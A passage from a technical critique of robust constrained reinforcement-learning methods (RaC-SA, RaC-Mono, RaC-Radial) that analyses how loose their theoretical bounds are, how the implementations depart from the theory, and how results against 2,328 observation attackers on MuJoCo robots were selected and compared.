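where ν is its learning rate. RaC-Mono uses a similar rule with the lower bound from Theorem 5, raising λ whenever that bound is negative.

A percentage is easier to choose than a weight, but when the return is close to zero, as it may be early in training, the tolerated gap is also close to zero.

### How strict is a 20% gap?

With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, so a 20% gap is at most 20. Since α is 20,000, the SA-Reg bound guarantees such a gap only if

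E[D_TV] ≤ 20/20,000 = 0.001.

In other words, the attack may change the agent's choice of action about once in a thousand steps. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a mean action, the attack could move the mean by only 0.25% of the noise's standard deviation.

A better proof could not relax this by much without assuming more about the task. Suppose the robot on the narrow ridge earns 1 per step until its first wrong action and loses 1 per step from then on. If an attack gives a wrong action a 0.1% probability at each step, the return falls from 100 to 81.8, a loss almost as large as the bound allows.

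RaC-Mono is also limited by the bound in Theorem 5, which, unlike CPO's bounds, is not exact when the new policy equals the old one. Suppose an attack changes the action probabilities by 0.05 on average and the largest worst-case advantage is 1. Keeping the old policy leaves the worst-case return unchanged, but the bound is −900 or lower. The constraint therefore rejects a policy that satisfies the requirement, and there may be no acceptable update.

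### What the implementation changes

The published algorithms depart from the theory in several ways:

- They drop the part of each bound that measures how far the new policy moves from the old one, and rely on PPO's clipping to keep updates small.
- They estimate the largest reward or advantage from the latest batch of data, although the theorems need the maximum over all states and actions.
- They rescale the robustness gradient to the length of the return gradient before multiplying it by λ, as Stooke and colleagues did for cost.
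- They cap λ at 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, depending on the run.
- They replace total variation with its upper bound from the KL divergence, which can only make the constraint stricter.

Proposition 5 of the paper covers the first of these changes. If the new policy satisfies the shortened constraint, RaC-SA guarantees that

J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ Δ + 2α · E[D_TV(π, π_old)].

An update with an average KL divergence of 0.01 can have a total variation distance of up to 0.071, so the extra allowance is about 2,800. When returns lie between −100 and 100, no gap can exceed 200, so the guarantee rules out nothing. If the largest worst-case advantage is 1, RaC-Mono's guarantee allows the worst-case return to fall by about 1,400, the same as CPO's allowance for cost. As with CPO, the evidence has to come from experiments.

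The cap on λ matters because a Lagrangian method can enforce a limit only if λ is free to rise. With the rescaled gradients and a cap of 0.05, the robustness term can never influence an update more than a twentieth as much as the return does, however badly the policy breaks the constraint.

The size of α also makes λ likely to reach its cap. If an attack changes the action probabilities by 0.05 on average, the SA-Reg bound is 1,000, while the tolerance is at most 20. With a learning rate of 0.001, λ would rise by at least 0.98 in one round. Unless training makes the policy extremely smooth, λ rises to its cap and is again fixed. Andam and colleagues publish learning curves for the return but not for λ, so it is unclear how often this happened.

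### A test with 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues tested eight training methods on three running and hopping robots from MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator. They tested each method on each robot against 2,328 attackers, whereas earlier studies used between 30 and 216. Each attacker learns how to attack the particular policy it faces. The attackers come from three families, with 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa, and they cover 776 settings with three random seeds each. The whole evaluation took about 33,000 CPU-hours.

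The table shows the lowest return across the three families. RaC-Mono corresponds to WocaR-RL, RaC-Radial to Radial, and RaC-SA to SA-Reg.

| Robot and base method | Base method | Base plus SA-Reg | RaC version | RaC gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | −89 | 4,397 | 4,670 | +4,759 |
| HalfCheetah, Radial | 4,028 | 4,614 | 3,728 | −300 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-Reg | 3,796 | – | 4,802 | +1,006 |
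| Hopper, WocaR-RL | 596 | 1,151 | 1,157 | +561 |
| Hopper, Radial | 859 | 1,054 | 1,487 | +629 |
| Hopper, SA-Reg | 1,129 | – | 1,074 | −55 |
| Walker2d, WocaR-RL | 185 | 4,444 | 1,603 | +1,418 |
| Walker2d, Radial | 543 | 3,977 | 4,644 | +4,101 |
| Walker2d, SA-Reg | 401 | – | 3,866 | +3,465 |

The RaC version beat its base method in seven of nine comparisons. It lost with Radial on HalfCheetah and, narrowly, with SA-Reg on Hopper. But RaC-Mono and RaC-Radial include SA-Reg's penalty, so the fairer comparison is with the base method plus SA-Reg. On that basis RaC won six of nine, one by only 6 points, and RaC-Mono lost heavily on Walker2d. The best RaC method beat the best fixed-weight method by 4% on HalfCheetah, 29% on Hopper and 5% on Walker2d. Much of the large gain in the last column comes from adding SA-Reg, which can also be done with a fixed weight.

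Each row describes one trained agent per method, which the researchers chose partly by its performance under attack. They picked agents with high normal returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, ran the full test on the rest and reported the best. This result shows what a method can achieve, but not what an engineer should expect from a single training run. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, reported the median of 11 training runs when they tested SA-Reg with DDPG.

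All eight methods went through the same selection, but the RaC methods had more settings to choose from. The search covered four weights for SA-Reg, while RaC-SA had four learning rates for the multiplier, four caps and three tolerances, or 48 possible combinations. The constraint was supposed to spare the designer a search over λ, but in these experiments it replaced one setting with three. Other differences between the methods also make it hard to attribute any improvement to the learned multiplier. The fixed-weight methods increased the size of the disturbance gradually during training, while the RaC methods used the full size from the start and rescaled their gradients. A version with rescaled gradients and a fixed λ would have separated these effects.

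The first three numeric columns below show the return under Robust Sarsa attacks for each tolerance η. The reported agents match the best tolerance in each row. The last column shows the largest drop in these agents' return under any of the three attack families.

| Method and robot | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 50% | η of reported agent | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 | 50% | 4% |
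| RaC-SA, Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 | 20% | 53% |
| RaC-SA, Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 | 10% | 33% |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 | 20% | 37% |
| RaC-Radial, Hopper | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 | 20% | 43% |
| RaC-Radial, Walker2d | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 | 10% | 17% |

A tolerance of 20% was the most reliable. A stricter tolerance did not always make the agent more robust. With RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah, tightening it from 20% to 10% reduced the return under attack from 4,680 to 888.

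Five of the six agents lost more than their constraint allowed (last two columns). The comparison is rough, because the constraint applies to discounted returns, while the test measured whole episodes and the results are interquartile means, which leave out the worst quarter of episodes. Even so, η behaved more like a tuning parameter than a limit, and the agent that lost only 4% had the loosest tolerance.

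### Adding a safety cost

A policy whose return is robust to attack can still be unsafe. In the two-action problem, suppose an adversary can raise or lower the chance of the risky action by 0.1. An agent that always chooses the risky action earns 1 normally and 0.94 under attack, so it easily meets a 10% limit on the gap between the two, but its cost is four times the safety limit. The gap constraint also doesn't cover attacks that raise the reward, which can be the most dangerous ones for safe policies.

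A designer who wants both kinds of protection would have to

maximise J(π)

subject to J_C(π∘ν) ≤ d for every allowed ν,

and J(π) − J(π∘ν) ≤ Δ for every allowed ν.

The small problem shows how the two constraints interact.

| Constraints | Chance of risky action | Normal reward | Worst reward | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of at most 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Worst cost of at most 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
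| Both, with a 20% gap | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Both, with a 10% gap | 0.074 | 0.444 | 0.40 | 0.174 |

When the allowed gap is 20%, the cost limit alone determines the policy. When it is 10%, the agent has to give up more reward than safety requires. The adversary can take away 0.06 of reward, which is 6% of a return of 1 but 12% of a return of 0.49. A percentage limit therefore becomes harder to meet as the agent becomes safer and its return falls.

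No published method appears to solve this problem. Xu and colleagues' TCRL comes closest. It has a separate multiplier for the worst-case cost limit and for each of its two reward constraints, but an agent could satisfy both reward constraints while losing most of its return to an attack. Liu and colleagues combined SA-Reg's penalty with an ordinary cost limit, but they fixed the penalty's weight and applied the limit to the undisturbed policy.

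Work on uncertain environments offers a partial model. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, 2025) presents a method that maximises worst-case reward under a limit on worst-case cost. Like RRPO, the method switches between lowering cost and raising reward instead of using a multiplier. It protects against wrong transition probabilities but assumes that the agent sees the true state.

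SA-Reg's bound could in principle serve both constraints, because it holds for discounted cost as well as discounted reward. A single limit on how much false observations change the policy would then limit both the lost reward and the added cost. But with costs of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that an attack adds no more than 1 to the expected cost would require an average total variation distance of at most 0.00005, a twentieth of what a 20% gap in reward allows.
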